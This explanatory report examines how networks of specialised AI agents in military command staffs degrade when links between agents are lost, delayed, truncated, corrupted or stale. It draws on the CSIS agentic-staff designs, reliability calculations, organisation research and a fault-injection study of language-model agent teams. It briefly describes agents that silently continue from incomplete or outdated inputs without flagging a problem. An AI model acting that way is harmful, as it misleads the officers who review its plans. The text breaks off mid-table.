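# Brittleness in networks of specialised AI agents: what happens to a command system when the links between its agents fail

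## What are functional AI agents, and what can go wrong with the links between them?

Armed forces plan operations through a staff of officers who gather information, prepare options for a commander and turn the commander's decision into orders. Each section of the staff has its own function, such as studying the enemy, arranging supplies, or planning artillery and air strikes. The United States military is now handing parts of this work to AI agents, programs that take in data, reason about it and act towards a goal without a person directing each step. If each agent covers one function and uses what the others produce, the agents form a network whose plans depend on the messages between them. Radio jamming, an overloaded server or a message cut off halfway can then spoil a plan even when every agent works properly.

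Jensen and Strohmeyer describe a small network of this kind in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report published in July 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. A few intelligence officers work with an intelligence agent to develop the courses of action open to the enemy. The estimate goes straight to a second agent that handles fires, the military term for artillery, missiles and air strikes. The fires agent works out where targets are likely to appear, drafts a plan for striking them and checks it against the stock of munitions. Human experts review what the agents infer before it reaches the commander. Jensen and Strohmeyer write that the arrangement keeps the familiar divisions of a staff but is "potentially brittle if the links between functional agents are broken". They do not say how many links would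 have to break, or how much of the staff's work would then stop.

A functional agent is an AI agent responsible for one staff function. A link is any path by which one agent's output reaches another, such as a radio channel, a network connection, or a message passed between two programs on the same computer. Jensen, in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), describes AI agents as "autonomous, goal-oriented software powered by large language models", the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The CSIS report adds an older idea from computer science, the agent function, which is a mapping from the data an agent receives to the action it takes. Such a mapping can produce an output from poor input as well as from good input, so if a broken link leaves a fires agent with only half an estimate, or with yesterday's estimate, the agent may still produce a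 plan unless its designers gave it a rule for refusing.

### Three designs for a staff of agents

Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the present staff is too large and too slow. Its form dates from Napoleon's time, and in American and NATO headquarters it has numbered sections: J1 for personnel, J2 for intelligence, J3 for operations, J4 for logistics and so on up to J9, which deals with civilian agencies. They propose three replacements and find a different weak point in each.

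The Networked Staff keeps the functional sections and gives each one an agent that works alongside a small group of officers. The intelligence and fires example comes from this design. Jensen and Strohmeyer fear broken links, but because no section has authority over the rest, they also fear that sections will interpret the same battle differently, misdirect their fires and duplicate one another's allocations.

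In the Relational Staff, a cluster of functional agents runs a whole planning cycle within seconds. Several clusters plan in parallel, and a person, probably the commander, chooses among the results. Jensen and Strohmeyer call this person the switcher. They call the design "brittle at the point of the commander", because an officer without enough experience will ask the clusters the wrong questions. Trained switchers would also be scarce, and an enemy could try to jam, blackmail or kill them.

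The Adaptive Staff is organised around the planning process rather than around staff functions. Officers prompt a planning agent, which passes its output to operations agents. These work across the functional agents and send corrections back. The commander steers through one feedback loop, while the agents adjust to each other through another. The danger in this design is delay, because agents waiting for an update slow the whole staff, and an enemy can lengthen the delay by jamming the updates.

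All three of these designs contain links between functional agents, though only the first carries an explicit warning about them. A Relational cluster has its own intelligence and fires agents, which must exchange drafts. The Adaptive Staff's operations agents draw on readiness, logistics and estimates of enemy movement. The designs differ in where people sit and how often traffic crosses a given link. Jensen and Strohmeyer write that the Adaptive Staff makes planning and operations "more tightly coupled", and they count this as a gain in speed. Tight coupling means that parts depend on each other with little slack, so the same feature that adds speed also lets a fault in one part quickly affect the next.

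### The test behind the claim

Jensen and Strohmeyer ranked the Adaptive Staff first and judged it the most resilient to Chinese attack. Most of their evidence came from language models. The team used Donovan, a Scale AI platform, to gather more than 200 texts, including American and Chinese doctrine, histories of military staffs and works by the social theorists who inspired the designs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini then used those texts to answer the same series of prompts. The prompts asked the models to work out each design, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess it against three campaigns from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, typically of Taiwan; a wave of precision strikes on high-value targets; and an amphibious landing. About ten officers discussed the models' output at each of three workshops in the winter of 2024. The models also gave each design 90 scores in total, with the following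 means:

| Design | Blockade | Firepower strike | Landing | Published overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked Staff | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational Staff | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive Staff | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff's published overall figure does not match the average of its three campaign means, which is 4.23. The overall figures for the other two designs do match their averages. At 4.23, the Adaptive Staff would still rank first overall, though it ranks below the Relational Staff in the landing campaign.

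Jensen and Strohmeyer found statistically significant differences between the designs using an analysis of variance, which checks whether averages differ by more than the scatter within each group would explain. But the scores are three language models' ratings of three written descriptions, so a significant difference shows that the models rated one description above another fairly consistently. The team did not operate such a staff or cut any links in a running system.

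The scores may also rest on an unproven assumption that the network would survive an attack. The models' outputs for the missile attack relied on a decentralised staff being able to spread its key functions over several sites, so that no single strike would stop it. Jensen and Strohmeyer point out that the Adaptive Staff's good performance in this campaign depends on a distributed, resilient network with enough computing power. The Networked Staff, too, earned its best score in the firepower strike, a campaign aimed at command centres and logistics hubs, where a staff would probably lose many links. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and ask the Pentagon to test how agents perform when communications degrade.

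The study's funding and Strohmeyer's employment bear on how to read it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also leads the department's work on agents, paid for the study. Strohmeyer directed a series of experiments for that office before he became director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which sells what the study recommends. The company's product page, *Agentic Warfare*, offers agent workflows to the military, and Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, describe its work on teams of specialised agents for military planning. In an article for War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, two Scale AI executives and a co-author acknowledged that the executives had a "commercial as well as patriotic interest" in American pre-eminence.

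These interests give more reason to claim that agent staffs work well than to invent a weakness, so the warning about links deserves somewhat more trust than the ranking. But a warning can also support the case for spending more on networks, which Jensen and Strohmeyer make.

### How a link can fail

Suppose the intelligence agent reports that an enemy tank battalion will probably cross a river by the northern bridge at about 04:00, and that refugees are crowding the southern bridge. The fires agent needs both pieces of information.

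The message may be lost, which leaves the fires agent with either nothing to plan from or a plan that ignores the crossing. Or it may be fully accurate but delayed until 04:30, when the tanks are already over the river. Delay does the most harm when the receiving agent stops and waits, a problem Jensen and Strohmeyer foresee for the Adaptive Staff.

With partial delivery, or truncation, only the first half of the message gets through. The fires agent has a bridge and a time but no information about the refugees, and if the northern bridge is out of range of the guns, it may propose the southern one. Corruption changes the content in transit. A single wrong digit in a map reference can move a target by kilometres. An enemy can produce the same effect on purpose by feeding in false data, a threat that Jensen and Strohmeyer discuss at length. Deliberate deception calls for different defences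 from channel noise, because a forger will try to make the message pass whatever check the receiver applies.

Data can also go stale, which means the receiver keeps using them after they have stopped being true. Suppose the link stopped carrying messages at midnight and the fires agent still holds an estimate from 23:00. The estimate was complete and, unlike a delayed message, arrived on time, but the enemy has since switched to a different bridge.

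A partition splits the network into groups that still work but cannot reach each other. The intelligence and logistics agents at one headquarters might lose contact with the fires and manoeuvre agents at another. Both groups keep planning, but their pictures of the battle increasingly differ. Jensen and Strohmeyer describe a similar situation in a Chinese landing, where electronic and cyber attacks cut intelligence, logistics and manoeuvre off from one another and isolate the defenders.

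Some of these faults are much easier to notice than others. A fires agent that expects a report every ten minutes can raise an alarm when none comes. It has no such cue when a message is cut off at the end of a sentence, a map reference is wrong but plausible, or an old estimate has no time on it. A failure is silent when a task fails and no agent rejected the faulty message or raised an alarm when it arrived. The officers who review the agents' work are then the last who can catch it, and they may have only the finished plan.

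Links can also fail together. A jammer affects every vulnerable radio within its range, and the loss of a data centre stops every agent that runs only there. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it invalidates any calculation that treats links as independent. Two links that each fail on one day in a hundred will both be down on one day in ten thousand if their failures are independent, but on one day in a hundred if every outage comes from a jammer that covers both, which is no better than having a single link.

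### Brittleness and graceful degradation

A network's brittleness shows in how its performance falls as it loses links. For a staff with ten links, let P(k) be its performance after losing k of them, as a percentage of its performance with all ten. The invented figures below give two contrasting curves.

| Links lost (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(k), brittle network | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 15 | 10 |
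| P(k), graceful degradation | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

A brittle network performs well up to some level of damage and then suddenly loses most of its function. A network that degrades gracefully loses function in proportion to the damage and in a planned order. For example, a staff might give up its long-range forecasts before its count of ammunition. With three links gone, the brittle network still performs well above the one that degrades gracefully, at 94 against 70. An exercise that cut only one or two links would make the brittle network look better, and its results would not show that the network collapses when a fourth link fails.

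A real curve would depend on which links failed and how performance was measured. If the fires agent gets all its knowledge of the enemy from the intelligence agent, losing that one link may do as much harm as losing several others. A fires agent working from stale data can produce plans as quickly as ever, so a test that counted plans per hour would miss the extensive damage that comparing the plans with the enemy's real position would reveal. The CSIS warning is a claim about the shape of the Networked Staff's curve, but Jensen and Strohmeyer did not measure any part of that curve.

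### What the American military has built by late 2026

By December 2026 the Pentagon had many agents in use and had announced a network to connect agents for commanders. The most widely used agents are simple. Pentagon staff have built more than 100,000 of them with low-code tools on unclassified networks, mostly for routine administrative work, according to Williams in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*. Others do one specialised job. One that a Pentagon team built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, the team's leader said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Agents like these mainly serve people rather than one another, so their number is weak evidence of how far the military depends on links between agents.

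Maven Smart System comes closer to a network. This command software, whose main contractor is Palantir, combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one display and lets users identify targets and weigh responses. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics and force readiness among its newer uses. Having fewer separate systems leaves fewer connections to maintain, but it also means that one outage could affect intelligence, logistics and targeting together.

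During the war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, built tools inside Maven beside the officers who needed them. Vincent (2026) interviewed the command's chief data and AI officer for *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. The official counted about 33 tools in the first two weeks, with about half still in use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). The team used a Palantir product that coordinates AI agents. Some tools combined data on munitions use to anticipate demand, and data feeds from Transportation Command now appear directly on the dashboard of the commander of US Central Command, replacing slides and emails. These feeds link the two headquarters, but not necessarily from agent to agent. The figures come from one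 official, and The Vanguard USA found no second report to confirm the number of tools.

Army Cyber Command has gone furthest in dividing a team's work among agents, though it defends and attacks computer networks rather than planning battles. In April 2026 it set up a task force to build agents for a handful of roles. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported that by October the task force had "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. The agents trained in a closed test environment before the command gradually let them work on the Army's live network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) that a human still safeguards all of their work. The command has not yet decided which tasks the agents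 may do alone.

The programme closest to the CSIS designs is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that it will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that in the longer term it is meant to provide a common network of agents in place of tools that each unit builds for itself. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners. A separate Autonomous Warfare Command covers drones and robots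 rather than staff work. It should reach initial capability by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The launch of Agent Network does not mean that it is in service. In its AI strategy, the Department of War described it as a project of "AI agent development and experimentation", and the June announcement does not say when the partner commands will rely on it. The department promises to test the network throughout development and fielding, but the announcement mentions no trial with links cut and no rule for what an agent should do when its inputs stop.

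## Why does dividing a staff by function make it depend on its links?

A functional staff gives each agent one part of a job that none of them can finish alone. A fires agent can draft a strike without knowing how many shells the guns have, but the strike fails if there are too few. A staff could instead divide its work by area, which organisation theorists call a divisional structure. One agent might handle intelligence, fires and logistics for a northern valley, and another all three for a southern one. If the two agents lose contact, each still has most of what it needs for its own valley. A functional staff loses more when a link fails, though how much more depends on how many links a plan crosses and how often a task needs more than one skill.

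### What the agents need from one another

The sociologist James Thompson described three kinds of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967). In pooled interdependence, units draw on a common resource without dealing with each other directly, like the branches of a bank. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input, as on an assembly line. In reciprocal interdependence, units exchange outputs and have to keep adjusting to each other.

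All three kinds of dependence occur among the intelligence, fires and logistics agents. If the agents run on the same servers and read the same digital map, they have a pooled dependence on both. The fires agent depends sequentially on the intelligence agent, because it needs a forecast of the enemy's position before it can plan a strike. The fires and logistics agents have a reciprocal dependence. Strikes use up ammunition, the stock of ammunition limits which strikes can be planned, and the trucks that bring more may need covering fire.

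Thompson matched each kind with a form of coordination, and each form takes more effort than the one before. Pooled work needs only standard rules, sequential work needs a schedule, and reciprocal work needs constant communication, which he called mutual adjustment. When a link fails, agents can still follow rules they received before the operation, and a schedule stays useful until events make it out of date, but mutual adjustment stops immediately. On Thompson's scheme alone, the link between fires and logistics would be the first to protect.

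The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties together make a system prone to disaster. One is tight coupling, which shows in steps that must follow a fixed order and results that a delay would spoil. The other is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Perrow thought that a system with both would have occasional accidents however many safety devices it had, because small faults would combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone understood them.

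By this measure the intelligence and fires agents are tightly coupled, because an estimate that tanks will cross a bridge at 04:00 is worthless by 04:30. Logistics has more slack, since guns with a day's ammunition beside them can keep firing for a day after the logistics link fails. Neither path is complex on its own, but what the agents share adds complexity. If an overloaded server delays both the intelligence agent's updates and the logistics agent's ammunition counts, the fires agent has data showing an enemy who has stopped moving and guns that have stopped firing, which together look like a quiet front.

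Perrow's categories are judgements, and he offered no scale for measuring them. A designer can still use one scheme to ask how much traffic a link has to carry in both directions, and the other to ask how long the receiver can manage without it.

### What five links do to a plan

Suppose a plan has to cross five links. A sensor reports to the intelligence agent, which sends an estimate to the fires agent. The fires agent asks the logistics agent for shells, the logistics agent answers, and the fires agent sends the finished plan to the commander. The plan needs all five links, an arrangement that engineers call a series. If each link works 95% of the time and the links fail independently, the chance that all five are working is

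0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774, or 77%.

Each link fails one time in twenty, but the chain fails more than one time in five.

A second path for each link, such as a satellite channel backing up a radio, makes the chain much more reliable, because a link then fails only when both paths are down. If the paths fail independently, each 5% of the time, both are down 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, so each link works 99.75% of the time. Five such links in series all work 98.8% of the time (0.9975⁵ = 0.988).

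Now suppose a fifth of each path's downtime comes from events that take out both paths of the link. Each path is down 5% of the time, so shared events account for 1% and separate faults for 4%. Separate faults take out both paths at once 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of the time. The link is therefore down about 0.01 + 0.0016 = 0.0116 of the time and works 0.9884 of the time. Five such links in series all work at once 0.9884⁵ = 0.943 of the time, or about 94%.

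| Paths for each link | One link works | All five work |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95.0% | 77.4% |
| Two, independent | 99.75% | 98.8% |
| Two, a fifth of failures shared | 98.8% | 94.3% |
| Three, a fifth of failures shared by all | 99.0% | 95.1% |

With a fifth of failures shared, the chain is down more than four times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Adding a third path helps little, because shared events cause most of the remaining failures. The money would be better spent on making the second path different from the first, for instance by using a cable if the first is a radio link.

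Jamming makes the independence assumption doubtful because one jammer can cover both paths, and an enemy who sees traffic move from a jammed channel to its backup can attack the backup too. The enemy also chooses when to jam, and will prefer the hours when the staff most needs its links. Links that work perfectly on ninety quiet days and only half the time on ten days of attack can still average 95% over the hundred days. On the days of attack, a chain of five single-path links works 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time. Even if each link has two paths that fail independently on those days, the chain works only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the time.

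Shared failures can leave the whole chain working more often than independent ones. If one jammer took down all five links together, and each was still up 95% of the time, the whole chain would also be up 95% of the time, because the outages would overlap. But during an outage the staff would have no links at all, whereas independent faults usually leave four of the five working. A staff that can do useful work with four links might prefer independent faults, even though the complete chain would be up less often.

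### Functional and divisional teams of people

Researchers have compared the two structures in simulated battles with human players. They did not cut the links between the players, so their results show how much each structure relies on communication and how well it performs while communication works.

Hollenbeck, Moon and colleagues (2002), in *Structural contingency theory and individual differences*, studied 80 teams of four people defending an airspace. Ilgen and Hollenbeck (2002) describe the experiment in more detail in *The Influence of Training and Structure Transitioning On Command and Control Team*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research. In the divisional teams, each member had one of each of four types of vehicle, while in the functional teams the members specialised. The experimenters also varied how predictable the threat was. In the predictable condition, aircraft started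 from similar points and moved from north-west to south-east, while in the random condition they could come from anywhere.

The functional teams did better against the predictable threat, and the divisional teams did better against the random one. When every aircraft took the same route, the divisional teams had important vehicles too far from it, and according to Ilgen and Hollenbeck, no amount of intelligence among the members made up for that. The structure mattered even though a team of four can coordinate simply by talking.

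The Office of Naval Research also sponsored a longer series called Adaptive Architectures for Command and Control, or A2C2, in which officers at the Naval Postgraduate School ran a simulated joint task force. Predictability had favoured the specialists in the airspace experiment, but in an early A2C2 experiment from 1998, a largely divisional structure beat a functional one on the planned, rehearsed tasks. Most of these tasks needed several kinds of force at once, such as infantry with air support to take a hill. Because the tasks were predictable, the designers could use a computer model to put the forces for a complete task under one officer, who then needed little help.

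Hocevar's *Autonomous vs. Interdependent Structures* (2000) repeated the comparison with 36 officers in six teams, each of which used both structures. Main tasks needed an average of 2.28 command posts in the functional structure and 1.52 in the more autonomous one. A task that takes n posts needs at least n − 1 connections between them, so main tasks needed an average of at least 1.28 connections in the functional structure and 0.52 in the more autonomous one. The functional structure therefore had about two and a half times as many places where a broken link could interfere.

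The extra coordination made little difference to scores while the links worked. The autonomous structure scored 92.2 on the overall mission measure and the functional one 89.8, which was not a statistically significant difference. Observers rated the autonomous teams higher overall and on the defensive tasks. Hocevar also added four surprise tasks, each requiring two or three posts to combine forces in ways the teams had not rehearsed. The functional teams were slightly more accurate on these tasks, at 90.8% against 86.0%, and about twenty seconds faster. These differences were not significant either, though the officers rated the functional structure better for the surprise tasks. Hocevar had expected this pattern, reasoning that officers who coordinate all the time get good at it. With six teams and scores near the maximum, the experiment was too weak to settle the matter, and practice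 between the first and second trials affected the results more than structure did.

A pilot by Diedrich, Hocevar and colleagues (2002), in *Adaptive Architectures for Command and Control*, shows a drawback of giving one player a whole function. Seven teams of six officers played the same mission under both a functional and a divisional structure. The functional teams did slightly but not significantly better at striking enemy bases and missile launchers, while the divisional teams were significantly better at shooting down missiles already fired. One player held all the anti-ballistic missiles in the functional structure, compared with three in the divisional structure. Diedrich and colleagues think that waves of incoming missiles probably overwhelmed the single player. If a failed link cut that player off, the team would lose all of its missile defence.

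The main experiment then tested whether structure or task was responsible. Diedrich, Entin and colleagues (2003), in *When Do Organizations Need to Change (Part I)?*, assigned 48 officers to eight teams, four functional and four divisional, and gave every team two kinds of mission. One suited the functional teams, because its tasks tended to need several weapons of the same type. The other suited the divisional teams, because a single task might need one weapon from each of three fields. Teams completed a larger share of their tasks when the mission matched their structure, but neither structure did better overall. Accuracy and speed on the tasks that teams attacked did not change significantly.

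When there was a mismatch, communication almost doubled in the functional teams and rose somewhat in the divisional teams. The pattern of communication also changed more in the functional teams, where 21 of 30 measures of who started conversations and about what shifted by at least half, compared with two in the divisional teams. This makes it hard to choose which links to protect in a functional staff, because the busiest links on one mission may not be the busiest on the next.

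Dividing a staff by function makes it depend heavily on its links when a single task needs work from several functions. In the strike planning that Jensen and Strohmeyer describe, each target needs an enemy estimate, a weapon and a count of munitions. A staff section that produces long-range weather forecasts for everyone would be much less exposed to link failures.

Human teams can change structure, but they find it easier to move from functional to divisional than the reverse, as in an experiment with 66 four-person teams that Ilgen and Hollenbeck describe. *Asymmetric adaptability*, by Moon, Hollenbeck and colleagues, traces the difference to coordination. Teams that start with specialised roles get into the habit of talking, which does no harm once their members become more independent, but teams that start out independent lack that habit when they need it. This is mildly encouraging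 for a functional staff that has to break into self-sufficient groups after losing its links, but the evidence concerns people who could learn a wider job. A logistics agent without access to fires data or fires software would still be unable to do fires work after losing its links.

### Simulated staffs with broken communications

Computer simulations let researchers break communications deliberately and repeatedly, at low cost. In 1991, the organisation theorist Kathleen Carley modelled communication breakdown with artificial agents that learned from experience to choose between two options. Lin and Carley (1992), in *Maydays and Murphies*, extended the model to a radar task. An organisation of agents had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly, neutral or hostile from nine characteristics, such as its speed and direction. Each characteristic took one of three values, which gives 3⁹ =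 19,683 possible aircraft.

Lin and Carley put the organisations under two kinds of stress. "Maydays" were rare and dangerous external events. "Murphies" were internal faults, including missing or incorrect information, broken communication channels and absent agents. The type of task and the maydays affected performance more than the murphies or the design of the organisation did. Training only partly made up for internal faults, and technology faults usually did more harm than personnel faults.

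Lin and Carley found no single structure that lost least in all conditions. Organisations performed better when their complexity matched the task's, and Lin and Carley argue that the most cost-effective design depends on the combination of task and stress. This agrees with the naval experiments. Their low ranking of internal faults is some evidence against treating links as the main weakness of a staff, but the radar task tolerates missing information well. Nine characteristics feed a single judgement, so an organisation that misses one can still guess well from the other eight, whereas a fires agent with no target location has much less to guess from.

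Later work used ELICIT, a game in which players pool pieces of information to work out the details of a planned terrorist attack. *Introduction to ELICIT* (Alberts, 2019) explains that groups of live players are slow and expensive to run. The Pentagon's command and control research programme therefore built software agents to replace them and calibrated the agents on data from many human games. These agents follow fixed behavioural rules, unlike today's language models.

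*Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space* (Bernier, Chan and colleagues, 2013) combined three versions of ELICIT with three other simulations for a NATO research group. It compared up to five ways of running a force, from the least connected, Conflicted, in which the parts of the force work separately, to the most connected, Edge, in which information and the right to decide spread widely. Each simulation exposed the groups to as many as 100 conditions, including slow networks and low trust. A group's agility score was the proportion of those conditions in which it succeeded.

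The researchers expected the more connected approaches to be more agile. Earlier ELICIT experiments gave some support for this, since Edge groups had outperformed hierarchies in certain tasks and environments. But Bernier, Alberts and Manso found signs that another variable affected how approach related to performance, which they thought was probably the group's initial level of connectedness. Bernier, Chan and colleagues therefore distinguished how a group intends to work from how it actually works. For example, a force that plans to collaborate cannot do so once an attack has destroyed its communications.

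The five approaches differ in who may decide, who talks to whom and how far information spreads, not in whether the staff is functional or divisional, so a functional staff could adopt any of them. Free communication might help such a staff find another route to its logistics agent, but it would not supply a second one if the first were out of reach.

### When two networks depend on each other

The physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) have a sharper result about sudden collapse, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a preprint of work that appeared in *Nature* in 2010. They considered two networks, A and B, with the same large number of nodes and random links within each network. Each node in A and its one partner in B depend on each other, as power stations need computers to control them and the computers need electricity from the stations.

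The collapse happens in steps. When some nodes in A are removed at random, their partners in B stop working. The damage also breaks A into separate clusters. In the model, only nodes in the main cluster still function, so the other nodes in A fail, along with their partners in B. B then breaks up too, which removes more nodes from A. The process ends when the two networks share a stable core or when no sizeable cluster remains.

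A single random network loses its main cluster when its surviving nodes average one link each. If the nodes averaged four links at the start, this happens once 75% of them have gone. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that two interdependent networks with the same starting average collapse when the surviving nodes average 2.4554 links each. That is 0.614 of the starting average (2.4554 ÷ 4), so the pair collapses once about 39% of the nodes have gone.

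The interdependent pair is also brittle, because it collapses abruptly, while a single network shrinks continuously to nothing as it loses nodes. Just before the limit, the pair still has a shared core of about 31% of the original nodes (1.2564 ÷ 4 = 0.314), and just past it has no core at all. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks (2020)*, a review of the field, describes the same contrast between isolated and interdependent networks.

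The 39% figure should not be applied to a staff of seven agents. The theorem is exact only for infinitely large networks. In a finite one, chance variation is on the order of one divided by the square root of the number of nodes, which is 1% for 10,000 nodes and 38% for seven, about as large as the threshold itself. The theorem also averages over random removals. For seven agents the threshold is 2.7, and whether a staff survives losing two or three depends on which ones it loses. The theorem assumes random links too, whereas a staff's designers choose them. Finally, an agent outside the largest group may be able to keep working. A fires agent and a logistics agent cut off from the other five could continue to supply and fire the guns they control.

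The mechanism may still occur in a small staff wherever an agent and a network depend on each other. An agent that manages the radio network, for example, may need that network to receive its data, so a modest fault in the network makes the agent worse at repairing it. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected nodes, which make a single network more robust against random failures, lose this advantage in interdependent networks, because a well-connected node in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in another. An intelligence agent with links to every other agent would have this weakness if it ran on one poorly connected server.

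### Does specialisation pay for its links?

The usual argument for a functional staff, as Ilgen and Hollenbeck give it, is that specialists are more efficient because they avoid duplicating work in every unit and can develop greater expertise. The benefit appears in their predictable airspace. Malone's *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects* (1986) describes the trade-off in terms of production, coordination and vulnerability costs. A broken link is a vulnerability cost, and a designer could reasonably accept more vulnerability in return for enough savings on production.

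With AI agents, the savings are less certain. An officer who spends years learning logistics cannot also spend them on artillery, but one language model can have a working knowledge of both. Dividing the work can still help, because an agent can handle only so much material at once and security rules may keep some data from some agents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles (2025)* treats the choice as a trade-off between the benefits of adding more agents and more varied roles and the upkeep of a larger system.

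Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent team on financial analysis, web research, planning in a game and office work. They tested 180 combinations of team design, language model and task, giving each design the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into parts that agents can do at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than the single agent. On the planning task, where each step depends on the one before, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Teams also tended to add little, or do harm, once the single agent could already solve about 45% of a task's problems.

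A military staff does both types of work. Agents can easily divide up a search of satellite images, intercepted messages and patrol reports for signs of the same battalion. Planning a strike is closer to the sequential type, because the target determines the weapon and the weapon determines the supplies. By this evidence, the chain from intelligence through fires to logistics is a poor place to divide the work, and it is also where a broken link would do the most damage. But civilian benchmarks are only a rough guide to staff work, and they leave out the separate databases and security clearances that might force a division anyway. The 45% figure comes from models available in 2025. As single agents improve, they will pass 45% on more tasks, and the case for a team will have to rest more on parallel work or restricted data.

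A divisional staff of agents would keep more of each chain inside one program. In the airspace experiment, which used human teams, the success of divisional teams depended on their members' cognitive ability, because each member had to master four vehicles. An armed force has a limited supply of very able officers, but it can run the same capable model in every sector if it has the computing power on site. Each copy would need its own access to intelligence, fires and logistics data, and some of that data would still have to arrive over a link. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would be weak checks on each other's plans.

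## What happens in experiments when messages between language-model agents fail?

Engineers often test a system's fault tolerance by deliberately causing faults, a method called fault injection. They drop, delay or shorten a message and compare the result with a run where every message arrived intact. Earlier researchers broke communications in simulated staffs whose agents followed simple rules. Agents built on language models may react differently, because they read messages in ordinary prose and can carry on with an incomplete one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, listed communication failure between agents among six ways such teams go wrong, but offered methods of analysis rather than measurements. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured what happens to a task when a message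 between agents is lost, late, incomplete, altered or out of date.

### How the experiment worked

Zhou and colleagues gave teams of agents 100 tasks from five domains: an online shop, the administration pages of a website, a Reddit forum, software repair and office work. In every team, a Worker did the task and produced evidence for its answer. Three workflows sent that evidence along different paths.

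| Workflow | Path of the work |
|---|---|
| Sequential | Planner → Worker → Verifier → Decision agent |
| Hierarchical | Supervisor → Worker → the same Supervisor |
| Flat | The Sequential path, plus a direct branch from the Worker to the Decision agent |

The researchers interfered with three kinds of message. An action request is an instruction to an agent about what to do next, such as a fires agent might send to ask a logistics agent to count shells. An observation contains what a tool or website returned, as a drone's picture would. In an evidence handoff, the Worker passes its finding and the support for it to the agent that checks it or decides on it, as an intelligence agent would when sending a finished estimate to the fires agent. An interceptor program changed the messages in transit without altering the agents' models or tools.

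The main set of runs had seven conditions. In one, every message arrived intact, and in another the action request never arrived. In the other five, the evidence handoff went missing, missed its deadline, lost part of its content, had its content altered or was replaced by an old message. The 100 tasks, three workflows, three models and three repetitions gave 18,900 runs across the seven conditions. A fault was scheduled in 16,200 of these and took effect in 15,882. Further runs tested network faults, the position of the fault and ways of protecting messages, bringing the total above 29,000.

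A failed run does not prove that the fault did the damage, because agents also fail tasks when all their links work. Zhou and colleagues therefore matched the faulty runs with clean runs of the same task, workflow and model, and calculated a clean-conditional loss:

L = (faulty runs that failed although the matched clean run succeeded) ÷ (all faulty runs whose matched clean run succeeded)

Suppose a team completes 60 of 100 tasks with its links intact, but only 15 of those 60 when the evidence handoff fails. Then L = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%. The calculation excludes the 40 tasks the team failed even with its links intact.

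Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. This rate averages three workflows that performed very differently, and it includes tasks that the agents could not do even without a fault. The clean-conditional loss, which excludes those tasks, was between 96.5% and 97.2% in the Sequential and Hierarchical workflows, where evidence had only one path and one bad message usually made the whole task fail. In the Flat workflow, it was between 36.8% and 61.6%, depending on the model.

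These teams were much simpler than a military staff. The longest chain had four agents, and the main runs broke one message at a time. A real staff would include people who could telephone for a missing report, and an enemy might break several of its links at once. The experiments also used small or fast models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters) rather than the most capable ones available in late 2026.

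### Why agents notice a missing message but not a shortened one

Zhou and colleagues had complete records of how the agents responded to 8,335 failures. Of these, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, meaning that the agents neither rejected the faulty message nor stopped work. The share varied greatly with the type of fault.

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
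| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Action request not delivered | 2.3% |
| Evidence handoff not delivered | 0% |
| Evidence handoff past its deadline | 0% |

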